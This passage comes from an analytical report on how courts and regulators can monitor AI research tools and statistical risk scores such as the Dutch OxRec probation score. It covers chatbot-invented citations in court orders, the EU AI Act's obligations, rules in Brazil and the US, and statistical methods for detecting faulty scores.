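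For a court, this means that a test from January may not apply in June and that errors are hard to investigate afterwards. Wingate named Perplexity in the letter but not the underlying model or its version, so nobody could repeat what the clerk did from the letter alone. Court decisions about lawyers are no more informative. Vaquill AI found that 466 of the 587 American entries in Charlotin's list that involve a lawyer give the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Nobody could tell from these records whether an update had made a popular chatbot worse at citing cases.

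### One mistake in many courtrooms

Different judges tend to make different mistakes, but if many of them consult the same model, they may all make the same one. Court staff in the Thomson Reuters Institute's 2026 survey mostly used public platforms such as ChatGPT, so it is likely that many courts use the same models.

Suppose 100 judges each need to know whether a certain deadline includes weekends. If they research the question separately and each has a 5% chance of getting it wrong, about five will be wrong, and it would be very unusual for more than a dozen to be. If they all accept the answer of one model that is wrong on 5% of such questions, the average number of errors is the same, but all 100 judges will be wrong on one question in twenty and none will be wrong on the rest.

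Shared errors are harder to correct because courts rely on disagreement to find mistakes. When two judges read a deadline differently, lawyers notice and an appeal court settles the point, but a reading shared by all 100 judges looks like settled law. Appeals also catch fewer errors when both courts rely on the same model. If a trial judge and an appeal court each have an independent 5% chance of error, both will be wrong in one case out of 400. If both accept the answer of a model with that error rate, both will be wrong in one out of 20.

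Using models from different companies would help, but perhaps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The overlap was greater among larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These were general multiple-choice questions, so the figure for legal research could be higher or lower.

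Nobody seems to have documented judges in different courts making the same mistake about what the law requires after using language models. The invented citations found so far look like separate accidents. A shared mistake would look different, and no one is comparing rulings to find one, so the lack of examples is only weak reassurance.

### How a false citation can spread

Courts follow earlier rulings, so a false statement in one ruling can spread to later ones. Suppose a judge in one county cites an invented case for the rule that tenants have 30 days to object to an eviction. A lawyer in a second county then cites this ruling. The second judge checks that the ruling exists and gives tenants 30 days, and adopts the rule.

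When one ruling relies on an invented case, a second ruling can cite the first and describe it correctly without mentioning the invented case. A citation check would then pass the second ruling and every later one that relies on it. A research tool that retrieves real documents might also offer the first ruling as support. To find the mistake, someone would have to trace the citations back to the invented case, and lawyers rarely do that for a rule that several courts have accepted.

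In the best-documented example, reuse went no further than one other case. Investors suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, cited Neals's opinion to argue that their own case should go ahead. According to Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed*, the company's lawyers replied that the opinion contained "pervasive and material inaccuracies", and the investors withdrew the citation. When the CorMedix defence lawyers wrote to Neals, they told him that the errors were already under discussion in the Outlook case. Reuse may therefore have helped to expose the errors, because it gave a second set of lawyers a reason to check the opinion.

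The Outlook investors put the false material into a filing, and no judge relied on it. There seems to be no documented case of an invented citation passing from one ruling into a later ruling in a different lawsuit, though such a chain would be hard to recognise for the reasons above. In Georgia, false citations have twice passed from a lawyer's brief into a court's order.

Legal databases now have to decide how to display citations to nonexistent cases, as UNC Law Library discusses. Courts have a similar problem with faulty rulings. Neals and Wingate both removed their orders from public view so that nobody, including people without a lawyer, would rely on them. That is sensible, but it doesn't remove the copies others had already made, and it makes the orders harder to find for anyone studying what went wrong. The clerks' offices still keep copies under their retention rules, and Wingate's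 original order is also in the court file as an exhibit to a later motion.

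## What the EU AI Act and court rules require after a tool is in use

Outsiders who went looking or losing parties who read closely found most of the failures described so far. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, makes some of that checking a legal duty. Its rules for court tools are detailed, but they don't apply yet, and Dutch officials disagree about whether they cover the OxRec probation score.

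The Act divides the duties between "providers" and "deployers". The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the amended definitions. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system. A public body can be both, and the Dutch probation service probably is, because it built its own software from a formula that Oxford researchers had published.

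### Which court tools count as high-risk

The strict rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which Annex III of the Act lists by use. Two entries matter most for courts. The first covers systems that law enforcement authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to assess whether someone will offend or reoffend. These authorities include any body that a state entrusts with carrying out criminal penalties, so the term probably covers the Dutch probation organisations, one of which belongs to the Salvation Army.

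The second entry covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. What a system is "intended" for depends on the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A legal research product sold to judges is therefore high-risk, but a general chatbot probably isn't, even if a law clerk uses it for the same research. ChatGPT and Perplexity, the tools behind the faulty orders in New Jersey and Mississippi, might not have counted as high-risk in a European court.

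A court that formally adopts a chatbot for legal research may become its provider under the EU AI Act, because it has given the product a new purpose. The original company must normally give the new provider documents and technical access. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, exempts the company if it clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The court would then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

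Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that do not materially influence decisions. A provider can claim the exemption if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects departures from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for a person's assessment. Software that sorts incoming files would qualify, and a program that checks the citations in a finished draft presumably would too. A tool that summarises legal briefs is harder to classify, because its provider could call the summary preparatory even though an omission could change the ruling.

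Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption, so a reoffending score based on personal characteristics remains high-risk. For other tools, the provider decides whether the exemption applies, documents that decision and registers the system in an EU database. The Omnibus removed the requirement for providers to summarise their reasons in the database, though authorities can still ask for the full assessment. A defence lawyer who looks up a court's research tool there will see which exemption the provider claimed, but not the provider's reasons.

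### Whether OxRec is AI at all

These requirements apply to a risk score only if it is an "AI system". The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions.

The probation service told inspectors that OxRec isn't AI because it does not keep learning. This argument is weak because the word "may" in the Act's definition of AI makes adaptiveness optional. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, side with the inspectors on this point and add that most machine learning systems in use today learn once, from a fixed set of data, and then stay the same.

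It is harder to say whether OxRec "infers" anything. The Inspectorate argues that it does, because a computer derived the formula's weights from the records of Swedish prisoners whose later conduct was known, which is how supervised machine learning works. Bijlsma and colleagues find the argument convincing at first sight but test it against two objections.

The European Commission's guidelines exclude very simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. This exclusion doesn't seem to apply to OxRec, which combines many factors in a way that no such rule of thumb could imitate.

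The other objection is stronger. OxRec comes from Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. The researchers decide which factors to include and how they combine, and the computer only calculates how much each one counts. A neural network could find on its own, for example, that young defendants with many convictions form a separate group. But naive Bayes, a method often used in spam filters, also only estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists call it machine learning. Bijlsma and colleagues conclude that the label depends partly on who uses the method and for what. OxRec counts as AI if the distinction is that statistics is used to explain and AI to predict.

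They leave the question open because both answers have awkward results. A broad definition could bring much of everyday statistics under the Act, including formulas that predict which students will drop out or who will develop heart disease, though not all of these uses would be high-risk. A narrow one would exclude scores that can lead to people losing their freedom, a use the Act singles out. The Commission's guidelines lean towards the broad reading but don't bind anyone, and the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide. For risk scores, the broad reading seems better because lawmakers included an entry on reoffending in Annex III, and it would achieve little if it missed the ordinary statistical scores that probation services use.

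The Inspectorate decided that the three scores for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences are not AI, because people devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues doubt this, since the scores also rest on statistical research and the exemption for human-made rules seems to be meant for things like database filters. In the Inspectorate's own figures, probation officers' final judgement matched the sexual offence scores in 82.1% of cases, compared with 78% for OxRec. The scores left outside the Act may therefore influence officers at least as much as OxRec, which falls under it. By the Inspectorate's reasoning, an American points checklist such as the PSA might not be AI either. A score that someone adds up on paper certainly isn't, because no machine is involved.

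OxRec also comes close to being illegal under Article 5 of the Act, which bans systems that predict crime solely by profiling people. The Inspectorate thinks OxRec fits that description at first glance and is allowed only because officers base their final assessment on more than the profile. The tool's legality therefore depends on the officers' independent judgement, yet the service's trainers compared this judgement to a coin toss.

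### Logs and human oversight

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace a malfunction and monitor how the system works. Deployers, the organisations that use such systems, must keep these logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's summary *Article 26*.

The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for a reoffending score. OxRec predicts reoffending over two years, so a service that kept its logs for only six months would delete them 18 months before it could know whether the predictions were right. Under the Act, the period should also suit the system's purpose, which is a good argument for keeping risk-score logs much longer. But six months is the only figure in the rule, so a busy organisation may well treat it as the standard.

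Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice odd results, interpret the output and override it. The article explicitly mentions automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

OxRec would probably need a new screen to comply, because officers could not see how much each answer had contributed to the score. The Act requires that officers be able to depart from a score, but not that anyone count how often they do, so a service could have all the required procedures on paper even if nobody ever disagreed with the software.

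The Omnibus also relaxed the rule on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support it, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

### The clause on feedback

Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk of biased feedback loops as far as possible, but only in systems that keep learning after they go into use. The probation service and the Inspectorate agree that OxRec doesn't keep learning, so this requirement doesn't apply to it.

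This restriction does not cover the feedback that occurs in courts, where a person's score can lead to a conviction or a lost job that raises their next score, even though the formula stays the same.

Two other provisions partly fill the gap. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training and testing data for possible bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs. It doesn't mention continued learning. The Omnibus then added Article 4a, which allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct such bias. The probation service could use Article 4a to find out whether people with a migration background get worse scores, which nobody has measured.

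But Article 4a only permits organisations to use sensitive data to correct bias, and does not require them to do so. It also forbids them to let other parties access the data, and requires them to delete it once they have corrected the bias. These are sensible privacy rules, but the ban on access could keep out university researchers, who have done much of the work on racial disparities in American tools.

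### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan. Police and other law enforcement bodies do not have to hand over data that could jeopardise criminal proceedings.

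Neither article specifies how often these checks must happen, sets a minimum accuracy for keeping a tool in use, or requires an outside auditor. Providers also assess their own risk scores before they go into use. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones may need an independent assessor.

The Commission was originally going to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus removed that power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Union made the change so that providers can tailor the plan to their own organisation. That is reasonable for an experienced company, since one form would hardly suit both a bail score and a program that screens job applicants. It is less helpful to a probation service that had no regular validation and might have benefited from a prescribed form with a section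 on validation.

Reporting also works poorly when the provider and the deployer are the same organisation. A court that buys a tool and notices strange scores has to tell the company, but when the Dutch probation service notices them in its own software, one department tells another. No outsider hears of the problem unless the service considers it serious enough to report to the authorities.

Article 73 requires providers to report "serious incidents" to the national authority, generally within 15 days of learning about them. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Assigning someone to the wrong risk category isn't on the list, so to report such a mistake, the provider would have to conclude that its own error had violated someone's rights, for example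 through discrimination.

OxRec's errors show how the reporting rule could fail. The Dutch government says nobody can establish whether the wrong scores changed any advice, let alone a sentence. A provider that took that view could argue that it knew of a software error but not of an incident, so the 15-day reporting period might never begin. An incident rule for courts would work better if a wrong score triggered it, whatever the judge then decided.

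The results of this monitoring mostly stay with the organisation that carries it out. National authorities can demand documents, and the amended Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain them through those authorities. Law enforcement systems are registered in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

Defendants have a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision only when the deployer makes that decision. The probation service uses OxRec to advise the court, but the court makes the decision and doesn't use OxRec itself. A defendant whose sentence reflects the score may therefore have no right to an explanation from either.

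### The new dates

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Omnibus postponed the start of the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone the chapter containing the articles on monitoring plans and incident reports. In practice those articles are delayed too, because they cover only high-risk systems and the Omnibus postponed the definition of those systems.

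Systems already in use by December 2027 generally have to comply only once someone significantly changes their design, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus kept the 2030 deadline but moved the cut-off for existing systems 16 months later. A court that introduces a new risk score in November 2027 will have more than two and a half years to comply, but if it waits until January 2028, it will have to comply from the first day.

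Whether the new requirements apply depends on when the first copy of a model went into use. A company that supplies one court in 2027 could therefore sell the same tool to other courts in 2029 without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not change the design.

This gives the service a reason not to improve OxRec's design after December 2027. Correcting the software to match the published formula is probably not a design change. Retraining the model on Dutch data, as the Inspectorate recommends, probably is, and so is removing the neighbourhood and income questions. The service can make these changes before December 2027 and still have until 2030 to meet the requirements. If it makes them in 2028, it must meet all the requirements immediately, while a service that left an outdated model unchanged could wait until 2030.

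Lawmakers made this rule because a redesigned model can contain new errors and should be checked. The Act is more flexible for systems that have passed their first assessment, and allows changes that the provider planned in advance, which could include yearly retraining. Older systems such as OxRec have had no such assessment, so this flexibility does not apply to them.

### Brazil and the United States

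Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. The resolution is stricter than the EU on risk scores. Courts may not base decisions on AI that predicts crime or reoffending from people's traits or behaviour, which would probably rule out OxRec. For the high-risk systems it allows, the resolution requires an impact assessment, regular audits and continuous monitoring, under a national committee for AI in the courts.

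The resolution also covers language models. Judges may decide whether to mention in a ruling that AI helped them write it, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. This is a clever compromise, but it depends on judges using the court's own system. That system would not record the use of a private ChatGPT account, like the intern's in the New Jersey case.

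The US federal courts have much looser rules. Their administrative office circulated interim guidance at the end of July 2025 that lets judges and staff use AI but warns them not to delegate core judicial functions such as deciding cases. It says users should verify what the tool produces and each court should consider writing its own policy. Judges check their own work under this guidance and don't have to report to anyone.

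Some American states have firmer laws on pretrial risk scores. California requires validation at least every three years and makes the studies public. New York's 2019 bail reform requires regular revalidation but sets no fixed interval, and it lets anyone request the studies and the underlying data with names removed. Idaho lets the public inspect the records that developers used to build and validate a tool, and developers cannot refuse by claiming a trade secret.

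| Rule | Who must check | How often | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider and user organisation | Throughout use, no fixed interval | Mainly the provider; authorities on request or after a serious incident |
| Brazil, Resolution 615 | Courts, under a national committee | Regularly for high-risk systems | Courts and the committee |
| US federal guidance | Judges and their staff | At each use | Usually nobody else |
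| California | Pretrial agency | At least every three years | The public |
| New York | Whoever runs the tool | "Regularly" | Anyone who asks |

California's law is much shorter than the AI Act, but it sets a deadline and a duty to publish, and the Act sets neither for risk scores in use. The Act covers more problems, including poor training and missing logs. The yearly public review of the federal prison tool PATTERN is more frequent than the testing any rule in the table requires.

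### What is known about compliance

Courts and probation services do not have to follow the AI Act's high-risk rules until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure compliance. The Dutch probation service had not begun to prepare when the Inspectorate investigated, because it did not regard OxRec as AI. It had also not carried out a privacy assessment required by older law, and apparently nobody had made it do so before the inspection.

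Much will therefore depend on who enforces the Act. Bijlsma and colleagues report that a Dutch bill would have the national data protection authority enforce it for high-risk uses. The authority's chair publicly named OxRec as an example of AI in March 2026, so the probation service may find it hard to maintain that the Act doesn't apply. Until the authority takes on that role, the most definite schedule anyone has set for OxRec is the Inspectorate's request for progress reports every six months.

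The 2019 survey on validation studies predates California's first deadline, so it cannot show whether agencies met that deadline. The federal guidance generates no reports that could be used to measure compliance. The faulty orders in New Jersey and Mississippi did not breach the guidance, because the judges issued them a few weeks before it came out.

### Audits and the independence of judges

Judges have a serious objection to outside audits. If a government agency can examine how each judge uses a risk score, it can also learn which judges release more people than the government would like. A judge who knows this may follow the score to stay out of trouble, and the audit would then increase the automation bias it was supposed to detect. In states that elect their judges, an opponent could use the figures in a campaign advertisement.

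France went furthest in acting on this worry. Since 2019 its law has forbidden people to use judges' names in published rulings to evaluate, compare or predict their decisions, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The ban protects judges from pressure, but it also discourages useful research. For example, explaining Kentucky's racial gap in lenient bail required comparing judges.

The AI Act is meant to allow supervision of the tool without supervision of the judge. Article 74 makes data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies responsible for supervising AI systems used in courts, and forbids them to interfere with judges' work on cases. This seems right for most of the failures in risk scores. An inspector can test whether the software matches its published formula, or whether a clerk copied a criminal record correctly, without learning how a judge thinks. The Dutch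 inspection took this approach and did not examine how judges had used the scores.

Because of that choice, the Inspectorate also could not say whether even one sentence had changed. To find out, someone has to study rulings, which can be done without exposing judges. A court can replace judges' names with codes before it gives the data to researchers, who can still see whether some judges follow a score and others ignore it. In a county with only one judge, a code would not hide the judge's identity, so the court would have to combine data from several counties or years.

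Another design leaves the audit to the judiciary. EU data protection law already bars ordinary regulators from supervising courts' judicial work and suggests that special bodies within the court system do it. Brazil's council has a majority of judges but also includes prosecutors, lawyers and citizens whom the legislature chooses. Such a body can examine sensitive material without giving the government power over judges, but judges may be slow to publicise each other's mistakes. In the two American cases, it took a senator's letters to establish that court staff had used chatbots.

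Language models worsen the conflict because the prompts are part of the evidence. A judge's prompts about a pending case could reveal doubts that never appear in the ruling, much like a draft or a conversation with a clerk. An auditor rarely needs to read the prompts. A court could publish how often its staff used a model and how many citations failed a check, and keep the prompts sealed unless a ruling contained an error that nobody could otherwise explain.

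## Which monitoring would have caught each failure

The EU AI Act will require organisations to monitor high-risk court tools, but it lets them choose the method. The choice matters because a check that reveals one kind of failure can miss another. The last column of the table gives the earliest date a check could have worked, assuming someone had run it properly and acted on the result.

| Failure | Time hidden | Who found it | Check that would have revealed it | Earliest date |
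|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch OxRec score: swapped formulas, wrong weight | About seven years | Justice inspectors | Scoring invented people with the published formula | Before launch in 2018 |
| US federal PATTERN score: wrong points and weights | Up to a year | Outside researchers | A second team recalculating the points from the original data | Before launch in January 2020 |
| San Francisco: jail sentence missing from a bail form | Days or weeks | The agency, after a murder | A second person scoring the form | Before the hearing in July 2017 |
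| New York: disputed answer on a parole form | Unknown; not corrected before parole | The prisoner | A second assessor and a duty to rescore | Before the hearing in July 2016 |
| Chicago research models: predictions too high for a later generation | Never in use | University researchers | Calibration by year of birth | About 2015 |
| Kentucky: judges followed bail advice unevenly | About seven years | University researchers | Override log compared across counties | Late 2011 |
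| Virginia: leniency towards young people with high scores | Years | University researchers | Override log by age | Probably the first year |
| Scores that raise later scores | Still unmeasured | Nobody, for the whole loop | Withholding scores at random and following people for years | Several years after the start |
| New Jersey and Mississippi: false material in rulings | Three weeks; up to three days | The losing side's lawyers | Citation check and human reading | Before filing, June and July 2025 |
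| Georgia murder case: invented citations in an order | Six months | State supreme court | The same check before the judge signed | September 2025 |

Courts can test software, rescore forms, count overrides and look up citations without knowing what defendants did later. Only drift and feedback require outcomes. (The date for Chicago is approximate. By then, the younger generation were about 20 and already had far fewer arrests.)

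### Testing the software with invented people

A tester makes up a person's answers, calculates the score from the published formula, and enters the same answers into the software. Any difference between the two scores beyond rounding is a fault.

Whether testing with invented cases reveals a fault depends on which cases the tester chooses. The man in the earlier OxRec example has served four months, doesn't misuse drugs and has other answers that add up to −0.6. The published formula and the faulty Dutch software both give him a 37.3% risk of reoffending, because two of the software's mistakes cancel out for short prison terms. A tester who tried only his case would have approved the software. If the same man had no prison term, the formula would give 29.7% and the software 37.3%, so the software would rate him medium risk instead of low.

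Neither man's case would reveal the wrong weight for drug misuse. The case of a man who misuses drugs and has served four months would, but the difference is less than two points, so the tester would need to take small discrepancies seriously.

A tester could cover OxRec's thirteen questions with about twenty invented people, each differing from the first in one answer. The tester should add people on either side of each boundary, such as one who spent five months in prison and one who spent seven. Someone other than the programmer should work out the expected scores, because a programmer who has misread the formula will probably misread it again.

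A tester should also check a tool's instructions. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the Dutch justice inspectorate, found no coding errors in the three scores for sexual offences. But the manuals for these scores require a combined score when an officer uses more than one, and the software doesn't calculate it. Officers may therefore combine the scores incorrectly. A tester could have discovered that the combined score was missing by scoring one fictional man with two of the tools.

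This test shows only that the software matches the formula. It would have missed the typos in PATTERN's published points, since a tester would have used the same wrong points to calculate the expected score. It also cannot show whether a formula suits the country or decade in which a court uses it.

Validating one part of a system can create false confidence in parts that nobody tested. Training material for Dutch probation officers described OxRec as reliable, but researchers had validated only its formula, not the software the officers used.

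### Scoring the same file twice

A second person can find input errors by scoring the same file without seeing the first form, and a third settles any disagreement. If each scorer independently got 2% of answers wrong on a nine-question form such as the PSA, the two would disagree about at least one answer in roughly 30% of files.

San Francisco's sheriff checked 22 forms, although the agency completed 8,134 in 2025. If about one form in six contains a mistake, a random sample of 220 would measure the error rate to within about five percentage points. Scoring those 220 forms a second time would take about 37 hours a year at ten minutes each, plus time to settle disagreements.

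But such a sample would give any one defendant almost no protection, because it would include a given form only 2.7% of the time. It would probably have missed the form with the missing jail sentence. Scoring every file twice would take about 1,360 hours a year, which is most of a full-time job. As a compromise, the software could flag forms on which changing one answer would change the recommendation, and staff could score those twice before the hearing. That group would have included the San Francisco form.

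Two scorers can also make the same mistake. If two US Bureau of Prisons employees both gave a prisoner credit for being on a course's waiting list, their scores would agree, but both would differ from the score the tested version of PATTERN would give.

For questions of opinion, agreement rates can mislead. If two assessors each answer "no" at random for 90% of prisoners, they will agree 82% of the time. To find out whether its staff understood "notable disciplinary issues" in the same way, a prison would have to compare their agreement rate with that figure.

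### Calibration charts and the OxRec numbers

To draw a calibration chart, staff sort completed cases into bands of predicted risk, such as 20 to 30% and 30 to 40%, and plot each band's predicted rate against its actual rate. They then repeat this for separate groups of people.

To illustrate an underestimate, the Inspectorate uses a person whose risk should be 39% but whom the software puts at 34%. Suppose everyone in a group has this error. Among 860 people in the group, the software predicts about 292 reoffenders, and on average 335 people reoffend. One standard error, the typical variation due to chance, is about 14 people, so the difference of 43 is three standard errors, which is a common threshold for an alarm. The number of people needed is:

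n = 3² × 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 860

The probation service completed about 840 scores a week, so it would have collected enough cases in roughly a week if everyone scored had belonged to the affected group. But it would have had to wait two years for the outcomes, so no alarm was possible before 2020. OxRec also predicts reoffending within one year, and the service could have started checking those predictions in 2019, though the errors may have been smaller.

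With 860 completed follow-ups, the chance of an alarm is only 50%, because the observed difference may well be slightly smaller than average. The table shows how many follow-ups the service would need for a better chance.

| Comparison | Average error | Follow-ups for an even chance of an alarm | Follow-ups for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One affected group | 5 points | 860 | 1,740 |
| Everyone together | 2.1 points | 4,700 | 9,700 |

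The error is smaller when averaged over everyone because scores that are too high partly cancel out those that are too low. With the averages from the Inspectorate's simulation, the net error is 0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.2, or about 2.1 points too low.

These calculations assume that the service has complete outcomes, that one person's reoffending doesn't affect another's, and that the true rate is 39% in both rows. They also treat the simulation's averages as if they described real people, although the simulation counted rare and common combinations equally. With a different mix of people, checking everyone together might reveal nothing. For example, if 44% of scores were 6.2 points too high and 56% were 4.9 points too low, the errors would cancel almost exactly, no matter how many cases the service followed.

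The sample from the first Dutch test allows a more realistic estimate. Of its 15,401 people, about 13% were prisoners known to have served at least six months. If that share still applied, the service would need about eight weeks of assessments to reach 860 such prisoners. Non-prisoners made up 41% of the sample, and 28% of them reoffended. The swapped formulas would have predicted about 35%. That seven-point error would reach three standard errors after follow-up of about 370 non-prisoners, the number assessed in slightly more than a week.

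The service would have needed separate charts for prisoners and non-prisoners. Charts for men and women would probably have worked less well, since each group included people whose scores were too high and people whose scores were too low.

Sometimes researchers have tested only how well a score ranks people. According to the Inspectorate, the Dutch study of STATIC-99R, a score for sexual offences, did not examine calibration. Nobody therefore knows whether a Dutch man with a score of 6 belongs in the "high" category.

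One chart also gives little information about how long a problem has lasted. *Beyond P-Values* (2026), a paper on medical AI, recommends reporting the length and severity of each period of poor calibration. The recommendation applies equally well to courts, because a five-point error that lasts a week does much less harm than one that lasts seven years.

### Repeated checks and false alarms

Frequent checks produce more false alarms. If a court checks 20 groups every month and sets the threshold at three standard errors, it makes 240 comparisons a year. Even if the tool works perfectly, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 48% (treating the comparisons as independent). With a threshold of two standard errors, the court should expect about 11 false alarms a year, and staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

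A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, limits false alarms over the whole monitoring period. For each completed case, it takes the outcome *y* (1 if the person reoffended and 0 if not) and subtracts the predicted risk *p*. In its simplest form, the value after case *t* is:

C(t) = the largest |(yₛ − pₛ) + … + (yₜ − pₜ)| for any starting case s up to t

If the predictions are right, the differences between outcomes and predictions mostly cancel out. If everyone's risk is five percentage points higher than predicted, their sum grows by an average of 0.05 per person. The chart covers every possible starting case because nobody knows when the fault began.

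Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, developed a chart of this kind for hospitals. Their method repeatedly simulates outcomes assuming the model's accuracy hasn't changed, then sets an alarm limit that only a chosen share of the simulations, such as 10%, ever cross. In their tests, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate when the method had too few cases to learn from at the start.

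Another test of the chart used old hospital records and a model that predicted nausea after surgery. Monitoring began in December 2019 and the alarm came in late 2020, although the chart suggested that the problem had started in May. Doctors soon know whether a patient feels sick, but a two-year reoffending score can't be checked for two years, so the same alarm would have come in late 2022.

One version of this chart uses the first cases as a baseline and flags later changes. It would have missed the errors in OxRec's formulas, which were there from the first day, because the wrong scores would have been part of the baseline. The probation service would have needed the version that compares outcomes directly with the predictions.

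### When the decision changes the outcome

Supervision can make a correct warning look false, and it can also hide a rise in risk. Suppose a court supervises every defendant with a 40% predicted risk of missing court, and supervision halves the real risk. If the risk without supervision rises to 60%, then 30% of the supervised defendants will miss court. Someone who compares that 30% with the predicted 40% will conclude that the score is too high, when it is 20 points too low.

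Hospitals have the same problem. When a model predicts that a patient may become seriously ill, doctors give treatment that can prevent the illness. Feng and colleagues (2022) propose checking only the patients who did not get that treatment, which works under either of two conditions.

If doctors use no information about patients' risk beyond the score and the recorded facts when deciding whom to treat, the untreated patients with a given score represent everyone with that score.

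The other condition allows doctors to use unrecorded information, as long as its effect on the comparison stays the same over time. In court, suppose judges leave defendants unsupervised if their families attend, and 30% of these defendants miss later hearings. If nobody were supervised, 40% of all defendants with the same score would miss them. If that ten-point gap stays the same, a rise from 30% to 36% among unsupervised defendants means the risk for the whole group without supervision has also risen by six points. The court can detect the change, but it can't use this method to tell whether the score was right to begin with.

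Judges may not behave consistently enough for this monitoring to work. In Kentucky, much of the early effect of the bail advice disappeared within five years. In the hospital simulations, the chart's chance of detecting a change fell by 30% when doctors began choosing patients for treatment differently just as the model became inaccurate. Feng and colleagues consider that timing unlikely, because doctors would have to know exactly when the model failed. But a court reform could easily change defendants' behaviour and judges' decisions at once.

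Trust in the score can also delay an alarm. The researchers simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When risk changed most among high-risk patients, the chart took much longer to detect the change because few of those patients remained untreated.

The medical method also works for court reminders and supervision, because defendants who receive them can still miss court. It works poorly for detention, because no one can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court if released (the selective labels problem). The method also assumes outcomes are available immediately, so it suits missed court dates better than reoffending over two years.

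A court can also give more weight to the people it observes if they represent many others. If judges release one in five high-risk defendants, each one released counts five times. This requires a good estimate of every defendant's chance of release, and it fails when that chance is zero.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared six such procedures with a naive one that ignored the effect of treatment. The simulated model predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and doctors could offer a follow-up appointment. After 500 patients, the researchers raised the true risk for some or all patients.

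The naive procedure gave the fastest alarm when risk changed for everyone, partly because treatment had already made the model appear less accurate, but it was among the slowest in other cases. The best procedures checked for overconfident predictions in any group, meaning predictions further from 50% than the true risk. Checks of average accuracy were easier to explain but usually took longer to detect the change.

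Searching only for overconfidence would have missed much of the Dutch error. A non-prisoner with a true risk of 28% and a score of 35% was scored too high, but the score was closer to 50% than the true risk was, so it would not have counted as overconfident. A court using this method would have to check for underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

Retraining a model does not remove the need for monitoring. In the 2022 simulations, retraining often repaired small errors before any alarm was raised, but after a large change the model stayed inaccurate for longer. Feng and colleagues also warn against using the same cases both to retrain a model and to check it. In the nausea example, they used 40% of new cases for retraining and 60% for monitoring, but a small county would hardly have enough cases to split them this way.

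### Withholding scores at random

A court can measure a score's effect more directly by hiding the score from the judge in randomly chosen cases. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that influence outcomes, calls such groups of cases "hold-out sets". Their outcomes can also help retrain a model on cases that its predictions did not influence.

If San Francisco withheld the PSA in 10% of its cases, it would have about 810 such cases a year. With a detention rate near 25%, it could measure the score's effect on detention to within about three percentage points. Judges would still detain some of the defendants in these cases, so the court would not know whether those defendants would have missed a hearing if released.

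Randomly hiding scores at single hearings would reveal little about feedback, because a person whose score is hidden this year may have a conviction that resulted from an earlier score. Laufer criticises validation studies for measuring people at only one point in time. To measure the whole feedback loop, a court would have to randomly choose people, rather than cases, and keep hiding their scores whenever they are arrested again.

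Withholding the score for an experiment raises a serious ethical objection when the score helps people. In Kentucky, the recommendation increased the rate of lenient bail by about 15 percentage points among misdemeanour defendants with no risk factors. If the effect were the same elsewhere, withholding the recommendation for 800 people would leave about 120 more of them facing money bail. The case for an experiment is stronger where nobody knows whether the tool helps, as in Dane County before its trial of the PSA.

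In the hospital simulations, random assignment sped up detection when risk changed among patients who got the follow-up appointment, because it put more patients in that group, but slowed detection when risk changed among the others. Feng and colleagues suggest studying methods that use existing variation instead. Courts that assign cases to judges at random already have one source of such variation, because some judges are stricter than others.

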